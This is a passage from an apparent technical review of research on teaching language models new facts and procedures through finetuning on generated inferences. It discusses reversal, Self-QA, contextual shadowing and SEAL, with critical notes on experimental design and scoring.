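With this data the model correctly named about 50% of the wives. A second task with parents and children gave similar results. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. Ma and colleagues used the best value in their main experiments.

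This refutes the strong claim that a left-to-right model can never answer a reversed question without having trained on the reversed fact, but it is a weak argument against writing reversals out. To write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", a developer has to know that "wife" reverses "husband", and anyone who knows that can write "Bob's wife is Alice" just as easily. The method also mostly failed at three tokens, and many full names are longer than that. Generating reversals directly avoids both problems, though the model may then store the two directions as separate facts.

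### Which inferences to generate, and how many

The gradient argument identifies which conclusions are missing from the training data but doesn't rank them. In the toy model, a reversal and a two-step conclusion are equally absent, and so are countless conclusions nobody will ever ask about. Usable information could rank them, but only for a known Y. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from samples, with an error that shrinks as the number of samples grows. To rank conclusions this way, a developer would need test questions and answers in advance, as with SEAL.

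*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses the same puzzle by measuring what a learner with limited computing power can learn from a dataset, excluding random content that no such learner could predict. Estimates of this measure tracked how well models later performed, and the paper aims to guide how people select, generate and transform training data. A developer would presumably still have to generate candidate text before measuring it. The value of that text also depends on how often the generator is wrong.

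The number of possible inferences grows quickly with the number of objects being compared. If a corpus ranks 1,000 objects by weight, comparing every pair in both directions takes 999,000 sentences. The ranking itself contains only about 8,500 bits (log₂ of 1,000 factorial), but a model that stored each of the 499,500 pairs separately, at one bit each, would need about 59 times as much. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 14 billion bits for a model with 7 billion parameters. Such a model could easily store every pair for 1,000 objects, but not the roughly 20 billion pairs for 200,000 objects. Training on every comparison would then work only if the model learned the ranking instead of storing each pair.

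## Controlled experiments with invented words and people

Lampinen and colleagues tested augmentation on four sets of documents about invented things and people. For each set, they compared finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents, putting the documents in its prompt, and finetuning it on the documents together with generated inferences. In each case, they asked the model questions whose answers followed from the documents.

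### Why the words are invented

The invented words prevent the model from answering with what it learned in pretraining. A model finetuned on "Dogs are a type of mammal" could list dogs among the mammals before finetuning, but a model that lists gruds among the abmes must have learned this from the finetuning documents.

The pretrained model, which serves as a control, did poorly on the tests without finetuning or the documents in its prompt, according to VentureBeat's *Fine-tuning vs. in-context learning*.

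The largest dataset replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words but keeps the structure of real categories and relations, so a model could in principle notice that gruds behave like dogs and use what it knows about dogs. To avoid this problem when they later tested a new mathematical procedure, Lampinen and colleagues invented the procedure itself, because a model can learn to map new symbols onto a procedure it already knows. In the category dataset, using prior knowledge this way would help all three methods, though perhaps not equally.

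Ghosh, Das and colleagues avoid words altogether in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They blame inconsistent experimental setups for the mixed results of earlier comparisons. To control every training example and know that pretraining didn't include it, they use a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. But a formal language contains no facts, so it can't show whether a model can use a fact it has read.

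### The datasets and the scoring

| Dataset | Size | Example of a training fact | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 comparisons | Femp are more dangerous than glon. | Are glon less or more dangerous than femp? |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of premises | All glon are yomp. All troff are glon. | How do troff relate to yomp? |
| Celebrities | 3,600 examples | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? |
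| Hierarchy | 110 categories in 2,200 documents | Gruds are a type of abme. | Which things are abmes? |

The celebrity examples are those of Berglund and colleagues. The hierarchy is the only dataset whose facts form one connected body of knowledge, with categories inside other categories and properties that pass from the larger to the smaller. It has four kinds of test question:

- Reworded facts, which the documents state in other words.
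- Reversals.
- Syllogisms, which join two facts, as in the deduction that gruds are rony.
- Category holdouts. The training documents contain only one fact about a held-out category, such as which larger category it belongs to, and the model must infer everything else about it.

Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to the candidate answers. This makes methods easy to compare, but a model can score well while rarely producing the right answer. Suppose that after "Glon are", a model gives "less dangerous than femp" a probability of 0.002 and "more dangerous than femp" a probability of 0.001. The model is scored as correct, yet it would write something else 99.7% of the time, so a user who types in the question may still get a wrong answer. When Chaudhry and colleagues had a newer Gemini model write out full answers about the hierarchy, even augmented finetuning did poorly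 without further training.

Small differences between methods on the two smallest datasets could also be due to luck. If each of the 100 comparisons gives one question with two candidate answers, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. On the 69 syllogisms, each question changes the score by about 1.4 percentage points.

### Results on reversals

Lampinen and colleagues present their main results as charts. In words, they look like this:

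| Test | Finetuning on documents only | Documents in the prompt | Augmented finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | near zero | near ceiling | near ceiling |
| Comparisons, reversed | near chance | somewhat better | best |
| Syllogisms | above chance | clearly better | best |
| Hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | above chance | clearly better | often best |
| Hierarchy, category holdouts | poor | little better | still hard |

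Lampinen and colleagues found that the near-zero result on the celebrities differs from guessing because the finetuned model kept choosing names that had come at the end of training sentences. Some of Berglund and colleagues' training sentences put the name first and others put it last. Finetuning trains the model to predict the names that come last, so those names become likely answers to any question that calls for a name. Names that only came first get no such training, so when a question asks for one of them, the model picks a name that came last.

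The model may therefore have learned the reversed fact but failed to output it because of its general preference for certain names. Chaudhry and colleagues removed that preference in their later experiments by also training the model to output random names from the dataset with no description before them, so that every name was a target at some point. The finetuned model still failed on the reversed questions, so the preference can't be the whole explanation.

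On the comparisons, the finetuned model had to choose between a true reversal ("Glon are less dangerous than femp") and its opposite ("Glon are more dangerous than femp"). Both options contain the same names, so familiarity with certain names can't push the score to zero. The model scored near chance. Putting the documents in the prompt helped less than it did with the celebrities, and augmented finetuning did best.

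The gains from augmentation on reversals show that a language model can write correct reversals when given examples, and that a target model can learn them, but not that the target model has become better at reversing facts itself. The worked examples in the local prompt already include reversed comparisons, and the comparisons dataset consists of sentences of this kind. A generator that follows the examples will therefore write "glon are less dangerous than femp", which is the correct answer to the test question, and the target model then trains on that sentence.

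That may be enough for a developer who only wants correct answers about a known set of documents. It also avoids a limitation of earlier work described by Chaudhry and colleagues, which trained models on each string forwards and backwards and so needed a fixed rule for the reversal. A generator can write the reversal as an ordinary sentence, and it can choose "less dangerous" as the opposite of "more dangerous" without a rule for each adjective.

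### Results on syllogisms

Plain finetuning did better than chance on the syllogisms, although the documents never stated the conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple association can explain this. After training on "All troff are glon" and "All glon are yomp", a model may associate troff with yomp, and it has seen many sentences that begin with "All". It may then favour "All troff are yomp", which happens to be right.

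Association gives the wrong answer on some syllogisms. A model that works by association would conclude from "Some troff are glon" and "Some glon are yomp" that some troff are yomp. But the premises don't establish any relation between troff and yomp, since the glon that are troff may be different from the glon that are yomp.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* argues, with evidence from five language models, that finetuned models draw implications by associating concepts, whether or not the concepts are causally related. The model appears to generalise when they are and makes something up when they aren't. If so, the above-chance score of plain finetuning is a poor sign of logical ability, because the same mechanism would produce errors elsewhere.

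Gemini did clearly better with the premises in its prompt, and better still after augmented finetuning. For the syllogisms, both premises are in the same training example, so a generator can reach the conclusion from a prompt that covers a single document, without the global pass. Only the hierarchy tests the harder case, where a conclusion's premises are in different documents.

### Results on the hierarchy

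Plain finetuning scored above chance on reversals in the hierarchy, probably because the model can also infer some answers from connected facts. Chaudhry and colleagues later split the dataset's reversals into non-strict ones, which the model can also answer using other facts, and strict ones, which it can answer only by reversing the original statement.

For example, suppose the documents state that gruds are a type of abme, that gruds are rony, and that of all the larger categories only abmes are rony. A model asked which larger category includes gruds could answer correctly because both are rony, without using the first statement. A score that includes such questions can therefore make finetuning look better at reversal than it is. The celebrity facts can't be inferred indirectly like this, which is consistent with the near-zero score on them.

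Putting documents in the prompt gave large gains on reversals and syllogisms and smaller ones on reworded facts. Augmented finetuning also improved all three. The documents already state the reworded facts, so the model's errors on them can't have come from a missing conclusion. Extra wordings apparently made the facts easier to retrieve, as they did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies.

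The category holdouts remained difficult. Suppose all the documents say about gruds is that they are abmes. To answer whether gruds are rony, the model has to retrieve that fact, retrieve a fact about abmes, and combine the two. If the question asks which things are rony, the answer is gruds, but nothing in the question points to them. Putting the documents in the prompt barely helped, so the generator, which works from the same kind of prompt, probably had trouble too. This matters because new documents often mention a person or product only once.

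Some of the failures on category holdouts may have occurred because the prompt lacked the relevant fact, rather than because the model reasoned badly about it. For the hierarchy, Lampinen and colleagues built the prompt from a random eighth of the documents. A sample that size misses a fact that appears in ten documents about 26% of the time, and a fact that appears in three about 67% of the time. Most facts in the corpus appear many times, but a fact about a held-out category is less likely to make it into the prompt.

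### Why augmented finetuning sometimes beat the prompt

Surprisingly, augmented finetuning could do better than in-context learning, even though the generated inferences come from a model with the documents in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues looked into one possible explanation, that nonsense words make it harder for a model to use a long prompt. They took the celebrity dataset, on which in-context learning was close to perfect, and replaced all the names with nonsense. Accuracy with the whole dataset in the prompt fell significantly.

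They suggest that a model's expectations about ordinary names help it find its way around a long text, and that it has no such expectations about nonsense words. Finetuning may partly make up for this by making the nonsense words familiar. If so, invented words make both augmented and plain finetuning look better relative to prompting, and plain finetuning would probably trail further behind prompting with realistic words. The celebrity dataset, which has plausible names, supports this reading, since augmented finetuning and prompting both scored near the ceiling and augmentation had no visible lead.

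Likelihood scoring gives augmentation a second advantage. A model with the documents in its prompt must rank the answers without first writing out its reasoning. The generator, by contrast, takes one document at a time and writes down as many consequences as it can, and the target model later benefits from that text. A fairer test would let the prompted model reason before it answers.

So the experiments give good evidence that augmentation beats plain finetuning, and much weaker evidence that it beats having the documents at hand.

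Augmented finetuning may still be cheaper than in-context learning if the model is used many times. Lampinen told VentureBeat that in-context learning avoids the expense of training but costs more per use, because every prompt has to include the extra text.

The recipe allows a rough estimate of how many questions a finetuned model must answer before it takes less compute than answering from the prompt. In the global pass, the generator reads the whole corpus once per document, or 2,200 times for the hierarchy. A model that answers from its prompt reads the corpus once per question, so the amount of reading is equal after 2,200 questions, or after 17,600 if each prompt holds only an eighth of the corpus. The local pass, the generator's writing and the finetuning all raise the break-even point. Caching reduces the compute for both approaches. A company whose staff ask thousands of questions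 a week about a fixed set of manuals would pass this point quickly, but a team with a single report and a few dozen questions never would.

Lampinen gave VentureBeat an example of how the method might help such a company. If a document describes XYZ as an internal tool for analysing data, augmented finetuning should help the model answer which internal tools for data analysis exist. This is a reversal, which the recipe handles well, but the study didn't use company documents or require the model to produce a list of tools.

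### Which parts of the recipe matter

Lampinen and colleagues ran several further experiments on the hierarchy to find out where the gains came from. They compared inferences generated with sentence-level, document-level and global prompts. All three improved on finetuning without augmentation. The global prompt was generally the best, but the differences were modest and the best prompt varied with the kind of question, so they combined local and global inferences for their main results.

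The modest differences are a little hard to reconcile with the theory behind the global pass. A generator that is given only one sentence can't write a conclusion that needs two, so if sentence-level augmentation helps on syllogisms, it must do so by making the two premises easier to retrieve. The error bars reflect variation between groups of test questions, not between repeated finetuning runs, so they don't show whether a small lead for one prompt would appear again in a second run.

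Splitting documents into separate sentences consistently helped with augmented data and sometimes hurt without it. (The caption on the chart of these results has this reversed, but that is probably a mistake, because the main text and the explanation both depend on splitting helping with augmented data.) Lampinen and colleagues compare the effect to "explaining away" in statistics, where an observation is no longer evidence for one cause once another accounts for it. Similarly, once an earlier sentence has made a fact likely, the model learns little from seeing the fact again.

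The comparison of prompts may overstate the advantage of augmentation over plain finetuning at its best. Every version in that comparison used independent splitting, including the baseline with no augmentation, and splitting sometimes hurts plain finetuning.

Finally, they repeated the hierarchy experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model in the same family. Augmented finetuning again beat plain finetuning. In-context learning did worse than plain finetuning on some kinds of question, including syllogisms, which fits earlier findings that small models make poor use of their prompts. So the advantage of prompting over plain finetuning, which holds for the larger model, depends on model size. A small model may therefore be a poor choice for generating the augmented data, even when it works well as the model being finetuned.

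All of these results come from two models of one family. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the findings should extend to other models, because both underlying effects, the reversal curse after finetuning and successful reversal in context, have been seen in several. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* gives them limited support, since it also found that the two kinds of learning differ across several medium-sized models. The argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't predict how large the gain will be for a different model, which depends on how good that model is at writing inferences and learning from them.

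### A new procedure instead of new facts

Developers may want a model to learn procedures as well as facts. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with a procedure, a made-up operation on mathematical expressions that they call the "derivatoid". Like the derivative in calculus, it has one rule for each type of function and further rules for combining functions, but the rules themselves are new.

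| Expression | Ordinary derivative | Derivatoid |
|---|---|---|
| 5ˣ | 5ˣ · ln 5 | x⁵ |
| 3x² | 6x | 5x⁴ |
| log₃₉(x) | 1 / (x · ln 39) | log₃₉(log₃₉(x)) |
| sin(x) | cos(x) | meep(x) |

For a power of x, the rule adds the exponent to the coefficient and then raises the exponent by 2, which turns 3x² into 5x⁴. Cosine becomes "morp" and tangent becomes "moop". For a product of two functions u and v, with derivatoids du and dv, the rule is:

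u · v → v · u + du · dv

To find the derivatoid of 35ˣ · sin(x), a model first swaps the two factors, giving sin(x) · 35ˣ. It then transforms 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin(x) into meep(x), and adds the product of the results. The answer is sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x).

The reported experiments all use products of functions. The models were tested on combinations that were missing from their training examples. A model might train on exponentials times polynomials and on logarithms times trigonometric functions, then be tested on exponentials times logarithms. Lampinen and colleagues were surprised to find that models did about as well on new combinations as on new examples of the combinations they had trained on.

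Here the model did have to write its answer. Lampinen and colleagues scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the output in the right order. The partial credit may be generous for this task, because the first half of every correct answer is the two original factors swapped. A model that learned only to swap them would match about half of the correct answer.

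Lampinen and colleagues varied the number of examples and compared in-context learning with finetuning. With few examples, in-context learning was generally better, and its score hardly changed as the number grew. Finetuning improved steadily with more examples. The finetuning results are less certain, since they come from only three training sets at each size, while the in-context results are averages over 3,000 samples. Finetuning also benefited from examples not included in these counts, because the researchers used a separate set of derivatoid examples to choose the learning rate and stopping point.

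Because finetuning was weakest with few examples, they tried augmenting the training sets of 4 and 8 examples. A short program added to each training answer a "reflection" that identified the types of function. For 35ˣ · sin(x), the model trained to write that this looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function, and then to give the answer. They used a program so that every reflection would be correct, which makes the result a kind of upper limit on what such augmentation could do. The reflections helped with 8 examples and less so with 4. Four products contain only eight functions, and there are six rules for individual functions to learn, so some training sets of four may never have shown a rule that the test required.

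Lampinen and colleagues then tried to find out why the reflections worked at 8 examples by changing them in several ways:

- They had a language model write similar reflections. These did not help, although nobody had tuned the prompt that produced them.
- They put the reflection after the answer. This did not help either.
- They replaced the names of the function types with nonsense, always the same word for the same type, so that "Linear" became "Glon". They wanted to see whether any consistent label would do, perhaps by helping the model group similar examples. It made no improvement, even when they doubled the training from 100 to 200 steps or used labels such as "Operation A".
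- They replaced the reflections with random statements about mathematics, in case the model only needed to be in a mathematical frame of mind. These made no difference.

The second of these results bears most directly on augmentation. When the reflection comes before the answer, the model writes it at test time, identifying the types of function first and then using them to work out the answer. Lampinen and colleagues think this is the likely explanation, though they allow that a reflection may teach less when it comes after the answer. If the gain comes from writing the reflection at test time, it belongs with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and has little to do with storing inferences in the weights. The experiments with facts about gruds and abmes were different, because the target model could not write anything before its answer.

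The failure of the model-written reflections matters more in practice, because generating reflections with a program requires someone who already knows the procedure well enough to code it. Lampinen and colleagues describe finetuning on a new procedure from a handful of examples as an open challenge.

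## Controlled experiments with hypothetical news

The derivatoid experiments tested whether a model can learn a new procedure from a few examples. Park and colleagues used 75 short news items to teach models new procedures and new facts together. They invented nearly all of the news but kept it plausible. The models wrote their own training text from the news, and the researchers compared finetuning on that text with putting the news in the prompt.

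### The dataset

The New News dataset has 15 items in each of five domains. Each item has five questions with four possible answers each, for a total of 375 questions. Most questions are about a consequence of the news.

| Domain | News item | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The "addiplication" of x and y is (x + y) · y. | What is the addiplication of 3 and 4? | 28 |
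| Coding | The Python library numpy now accepts "dim" as another name for "axis". | What does a piece of code that uses "dim" print? | [4, 6] |
| Discoveries | An astrophysicist finds an alien signal in Morse code. | Are we alone in the universe? | Signals suggest we might not be. |
| Leaderboards | A new 1,200-metre skyscraper is the world's tallest. | Would a 1,000-metre skyscraper be the tallest? | No |
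| Events | Puerto Rico becomes the 51st US state. | Which states have two-word names without "New", "North", "South" or "West"? | Rhode Island and Puerto Rico |

To answer the first question, a model has to recall the definition, put in the numbers and compute (3 + 4) · 4 = 28. The other options are 7, 12 and 24. A model that only guesses from the name could easily choose 7, the sum of 3 and 4, or 12, their product. Most questions include a wrong answer that is plausible without having seen the news.

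Park and colleagues wrote nearly all of the dataset by hand. They had tried OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, but the news the models produced was often too vague to have definite consequences. Some of the models' questions made no sense without the news, and others gave the answer away.

The items use ordinary words, unlike the gruds and abmes of the previous section, so a model can combine the news with what it has already learned about planets or programming. But a model can sometimes answer without the news. Before any finetuning, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered that the dissolution of the European Union (an invented event) had taken many people by surprise. Park and colleagues therefore also measured each model's accuracy before finetuning. One item matched a real event, Donald Trump's launch of a cryptocurrency called $TRUMP in January 2025. The models they used came out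 in 2024, so they couldn't have been trained on reports of the launch, but newer models could have been.

### From a news item to training data

The experiments used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model generated paraphrases, implications and Self-QA data from the news, using the prompts described earlier. For addiplication, the first Self-QA conversation might produce "What is the addiplication of 2 and 5?" The model then works out the answer, (2 + 5) · 5 = 35, in a separate conversation with the definition in its prompt again. The training example contains the question and the reasoned answer, without the news item. Because each question is answered in its own conversation, a bad answer can't affect the next one.

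The paraphrases and implications became simpler training examples, in which the user's turn is a general request such as "Tell me more about addiplication" and the assistant's turn is the generated passage.

Park and colleagues turned each news item, usually one or two sentences long, into 1,024 training conversations. They combined the conversations for all 15 items in a domain into one training set of 15,360 and trained on it for four epochs. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and computed the loss only on the assistant's words.

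Some of the generated text was poor. A 7B model generated a question about how much a newly discovered bird weighs, then answered that the news gave only its height. Another of its questions began with stray labels from the chat format, and the answer was a new prompt about Canada's flag and capital. Some answers also referred to what "the news states", despite the instruction to answer as if the model already knew the news.

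### Testing the models

At test time, the models were given the question and its four options, wrote out their reasoning and then gave a letter. They answered every question five times, with the options in random order. Park and colleagues avoided the likelihood scoring that Lampinen and colleagues used because they think it depends on irrelevant details of wording and measures how familiar a sentence is. They wanted to test whether a model can reason its way to the answer.

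Their own method has a different weakness. It looks for the text after "Answer:", so it can miss a correct reply in another format. After finetuning on paraphrases, the smallest model correctly wrote that "the most appropriate answer is A", but this would get no credit under the stated rule. Small models may therefore score low partly because they fail to follow instructions.

Multiple choice also makes some questions easier, because the right option can contain words from the news, such as the name of a newly discovered flower. A model might recognise the name without being able to produce it. The mathematics questions mostly avoid this problem, since an option like "28" doesn't reveal the definition.

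### Which training data worked

Models with at least 3 billion parameters did well when they had the news in their prompt. The two smallest often failed even then, so they had trouble with the reasoning itself. Plain finetuning on the news was far worse than in-context learning in every domain.

Self-QA was consistently the best of the three kinds of generated text. Park and colleagues report accuracies only in charts. After training on Self-QA data, the larger models come close to in-context accuracy on mathematics and coding, but the gap to in-context accuracy is wider for discoveries, leaderboards and events. On the 14B model, implications also gave a significant improvement, but paraphrases were ineffective. A later version of the paper reports that the method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B.

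In-context accuracy is a fair target here because most of the questions need only a step or two of reasoning from a short text. It would be a weaker target for harder questions. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, which uses invented networks of facts, found that in-context learning gets worse as questions require more steps.

In sample answers, models trained with the weaker methods fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. One news item announced that Git, a tool for managing code, had a new AI strategy for merging changes. After plain finetuning on it, the 32B model still reasoned that Git has no such strategy. A 7B model was trained on paraphrases of news that an AI system was now mayor of Helsinki, but when asked who the mayor was, it named a human politician.

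Self-QA models often recalled the news, though not always accurately. The 14B model correctly answered that a 1,000-metre skyscraper wouldn't be the world's tallest, but it described the 1,200-metre one as still under construction, which the news didn't say. A 7B model correctly explained why research stations at the South Pole had closed, but it attributed its answer to "the news provided", although its prompt contained no news. It probably picked up the phrase from its training answers.

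These results probably overstate the accuracy of every finetuning method a little. Park and colleagues tested each model at eleven points during training, including the start, and reported its highest score on the test questions. A model that guessed every answer would average 25%, but the best of its eleven scores would be about 3.5 points higher by luck alone, which is too little to explain a large gap between methods. Reporting the highest score helped plain finetuning most, since its accuracy almost always fell to zero by the end. Zero is worse than guessing, so by then the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required format. The small models often scored best before any finetuning, which means that training never helped in those cases.

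### Why questions may work better than paraphrases

A paraphrase teaches the model to repeat a definition when someone asks about addiplication in general. The test question asks only for a calculation, so the model has to recall the definition unprompted. Self-QA trains the model to do this. In one training answer about an invented operation called "logdiff", the model restates the formula and then works out which values it can take. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models could use stored facts far better when they wrote them down first.

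Jang and colleagues give more direct evidence that the way a model learns a fact affects which requests can retrieve it. They finetuned Pythia-410M on sentences about invented capitals, "The capital of X is Y", while shifting the model's internal state towards the one that a different request, such as "Capital of X:", would produce. They calculated the shift from other facts. At test time they removed the shift and used a request whose internal state had played no part in the calculation, "The capital of X:". The model completed this request correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after training on the same text without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random shift. Training on questions may work in a similar way, by having the model learn the news while it is in the state that a question produces.

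More repetition doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that training on one repeated statement could teach a model to recite a fact but not necessarily to use it. Going from 24 to 192 training steps didn't improve accuracy on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. When the 192 steps were spread over 24 different prompts that asked the model to recall or restate the fact, the accuracy gap shrank to 5.4 percentage points. None of these prompts gave the model worked conclusions, which makes it harder to explain why paraphrases did so little for Park and colleagues. Their paraphrases may have helped less because they all answered the same general request, while the 24 prompts varied what the model had to respond to.

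It is less clear why mathematics and coding gained the most. One possible reason is that new terms like "addiplication" have no older meaning to compete with, whereas news about the mayor of Helsinki competes with what the model already knew. But that can't be the whole reason, because the coding items also change things the model already knew, such as how numpy works. Self-QA may also produce practice questions very close to the test questions in these domains. Questions generated about addiplication will naturally involve finding the addiplication of two numbers, which is also what the test requires. A question about whether we are alone in the universe is much harder to anticipate from a news item about an astrophysicist.

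### Contextual shadowing

The benefit of Self-QA almost disappears when the training examples also contain the news. This is the contextual shadowing effect introduced earlier. In these examples, the assistant states the news, then the user asks a Self-QA question and the assistant answers it.

The toy model from the theory section gives an idea of how much learning is lost. There, a training step of size 1 raises the score of the correct word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the correct answer is "28", and treat it as a single token. The probabilities here are made up:

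| Training example | Probability of "28" before training | Increase in its score |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then answer | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| News, question, then answer | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When the news comes first, the increase is 19 times smaller. The same happens when a Self-QA answer restates the formula (x + y) · y, because the model can copy the formula from the news and so is not trained to recall it.

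The news is the only part of the example that the model can't predict. Since the assistant states the news, it should still count towards the loss, and the model should learn about as much as it would from plain finetuning.

The effect appeared with all three kinds of generated text and at every model size. Lampinen and colleagues suggested a closely related effect, explaining-away, as the reason splitting documents into sentences helps.

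Shadowing could also affect ordinary documents. Textbooks and scientific papers often define a term and then use it for many pages. Park and colleagues point out that a model finetuned on the whole text at once would learn little from the later uses, because the definition is already in its context. They suggest the same might be true of pretraining.

Related work supports the general idea. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) finetuned Qwen3 models on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with varying amounts of relevant text in the training examples. Models trained with more text learned to rely on having a passage at test time. They answered better when the passage was helpful, but generally worse when it contradicted the right answer or when there was no passage.

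*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a slightly different problem. It found that models trained on a long text recalled facts from later in the text less well, and that putting the earlier text back in the prompt restored their recall. These models did learn the facts, but their recall depended on the earlier text. In contextual shadowing, the context already makes the answer easy to predict, so training does little to teach it. Putting the news back in the prompt couldn't distinguish these two problems in Park and colleagues' experiment, because the model would read the answer from the news in either case.

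In both cases, the generator needs the source text in its prompt, but the training examples should leave it out.

### The curse of overexposure

Finetuning can also make a model worse at using the same news in its prompt. Park and colleagues tested their models with and without the news in the prompt throughout training. In most runs, accuracy with the news in the prompt fell at some point, which they call the curse of overexposure. One 7B model got better at closed-book questions about events while getting worse at the same questions with the news in its prompt.

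They suspect that too much training on the news damages the mechanism the model uses for in-context learning, but they say their experiments can't identify the cause. Forgetting the answer format can't explain the runs in which closed-book accuracy rose, because it would have lowered scores on both tests.

The effect also appeared with plain finetuning, and longer training often reversed it. It could still matter to a company that finetunes a model on its manuals and also retrieves pages from them for the prompt. Testing the model only on closed-book questions wouldn't reveal the loss.

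*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) added facts to pretraining data between 10 and 10,000 times each and tested whether models could recall them. Above a certain number of repetitions, recall got worse, and eventually it was lower than in models that had never seen the added facts. Larger models reached this point earlier. This loss of recall differs from the curse of overexposure, which affects how a model uses a text in its prompt. It is unknown whether 1,024 finetuning conversations per news item come near such a limit.

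### Six generators and six target models

Larger models gained more from Self-QA, which could mean that they write better training data or that they learn more from it. Park and colleagues measured average accuracy on mathematics and coding for all 36 pairings of the six generators with the six target models, and found that both factors matter.

The successful combinations formed a rectangle on the grid because the generator and the target model each had to reach a minimum size. Even data from the 32B model did not make up for a target model that was too small.

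A minimum for the target model makes sense, because the smallest models often got these questions wrong even with the news in the prompt. Storing the definition of addiplication doesn't help a model that can't reliably apply it. The generator must also be able to apply the news in order to write correct answers. A developer therefore can't expect a stronger generator to fully make up for a small target model. If the target model is strong, the developer may be able to use a cheaper generator. The experiment covered only the two domains where Self-QA works best, so the minimums could be higher for other kinds of news.

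### Compute and accuracy

Park and colleagues also found that, for Self-QA on the mathematics items, models with 3 billion parameters or more reached about the same accuracy when finetuned with the same amount of compute. Processing a token takes roughly ten times as much compute in the 32B model as in the 3B one, so the larger model must have reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as much training text.

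If this holds more widely, teaching a set of facts to a given accuracy wouldn't take less compute with a smaller model, at least above 3 billion parameters, and a larger model would need fewer synthetic tokens. The relation did not hold below 3 billion parameters. The 0.5B and 1.5B models were less accurate than the 14B model even when Park and colleagues gave them as much compute.

They call this preliminary evidence of a scaling law, which is a strong term for a pattern seen in one domain. The mathematics set has only 15 items and 75 questions, so one question changes the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. They say it is unclear how far the pattern extends to other datasets and model sizes.

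## Closed-book tests on real document collections

The news items in Park and colleagues' experiments were a sentence or two long. The documents a developer wants a model to learn are usually longer, and their writers didn't have a test in mind. Since 2025, several research groups have tried augmentation on collections of existing documents. In each case, the target model trains on text generated from a fixed collection and then answers closed-book questions about that collection.

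### The collections and the yardsticks

| Collection | Documents | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 200 Wikipedia passages of about 150 tokens | 974, with short answers |
| SimpleWikiQA | The Wikipedia pages behind a set of obscure facts | 3,449, with short answers |
| QuALITY | 265 texts, mostly stories, of 5,000 to 6,000 tokens | 4,609, multiple choice |
| LongHealth | 400 medical documents of about 12,000 tokens | 400, multiple choice |
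| FinanceBench | Financial reports of listed companies, about 16,000 tokens each | 150 or 10,231, depending on the study |
| MultiHop-RAG | 609 articles | Questions that need several articles |

SQuAD originally tested reading. Its questions came with the passage, and each answer was a phrase in it. The closed-book version withholds the passage.

Researchers compare closed-book scores with two baselines. One is the accuracy of a model that has the right document in its prompt. The other is the accuracy of a model using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program looks for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. RAG is the more practical comparison because most developers would use it instead of finetuning. It usually also scores lower than a model given the right document, since the search can miss the passage needed to answer the question.

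### Rewarding the generator for useful text

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed SEAL, the method that rewards a generator according to how well a model learns from its text. Each round has five steps:

1. Take 50 SQuAD passages with their questions and answers.
2. For each passage, have Qwen2.5-7B write five lists of implications.
3. Finetune a separate copy of the model on each list and ask it the questions about that passage. Repeat this three times and average the scores.
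4. For each passage, keep the list that led to the highest accuracy.
5. Finetune the generator on the 50 winning lists, so that it writes more lists like them.

Step 3 needs 750 finetuning runs, which took about six hours on two H100 chips. The test passages have about five questions each. If the training passages do too, each list's score is based on about 15 graded answers, so some lists will win by luck.

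After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the generator on 200 new passages. They first finetuned on one passage at a time, then on all 200 together, with five lists for each passage. The table gives the share of questions the finetuned model answered correctly.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and Qwen2.5-7B's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
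| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model answers a third of the questions before any finetuning, probably because it read Wikipedia in pretraining. Training on the passage itself adds almost nothing. In the single-passage test, SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 is about seven of the 974 questions, so the two are better treated as equal. Matching GPT-4.1 is still a good result for a generator with 7 billion parameters.

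The prompt turned out to matter about as much as the reward. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the single-passage test with five different prompts:

| What the prompt asks for | Before reward training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| A few different rewrites | 49.4% | 55.6% |
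| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

In Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, asking for a few rewrites, with no reward training, worked better than asking for a list of implications with reward training. Questions and answers did worst before reward training, although they were the best format in Park and colleagues' experiments. But Zweiger and colleagues asked for all the questions and answers at once, whereas Self-QA generates each answer separately, with reasoning.

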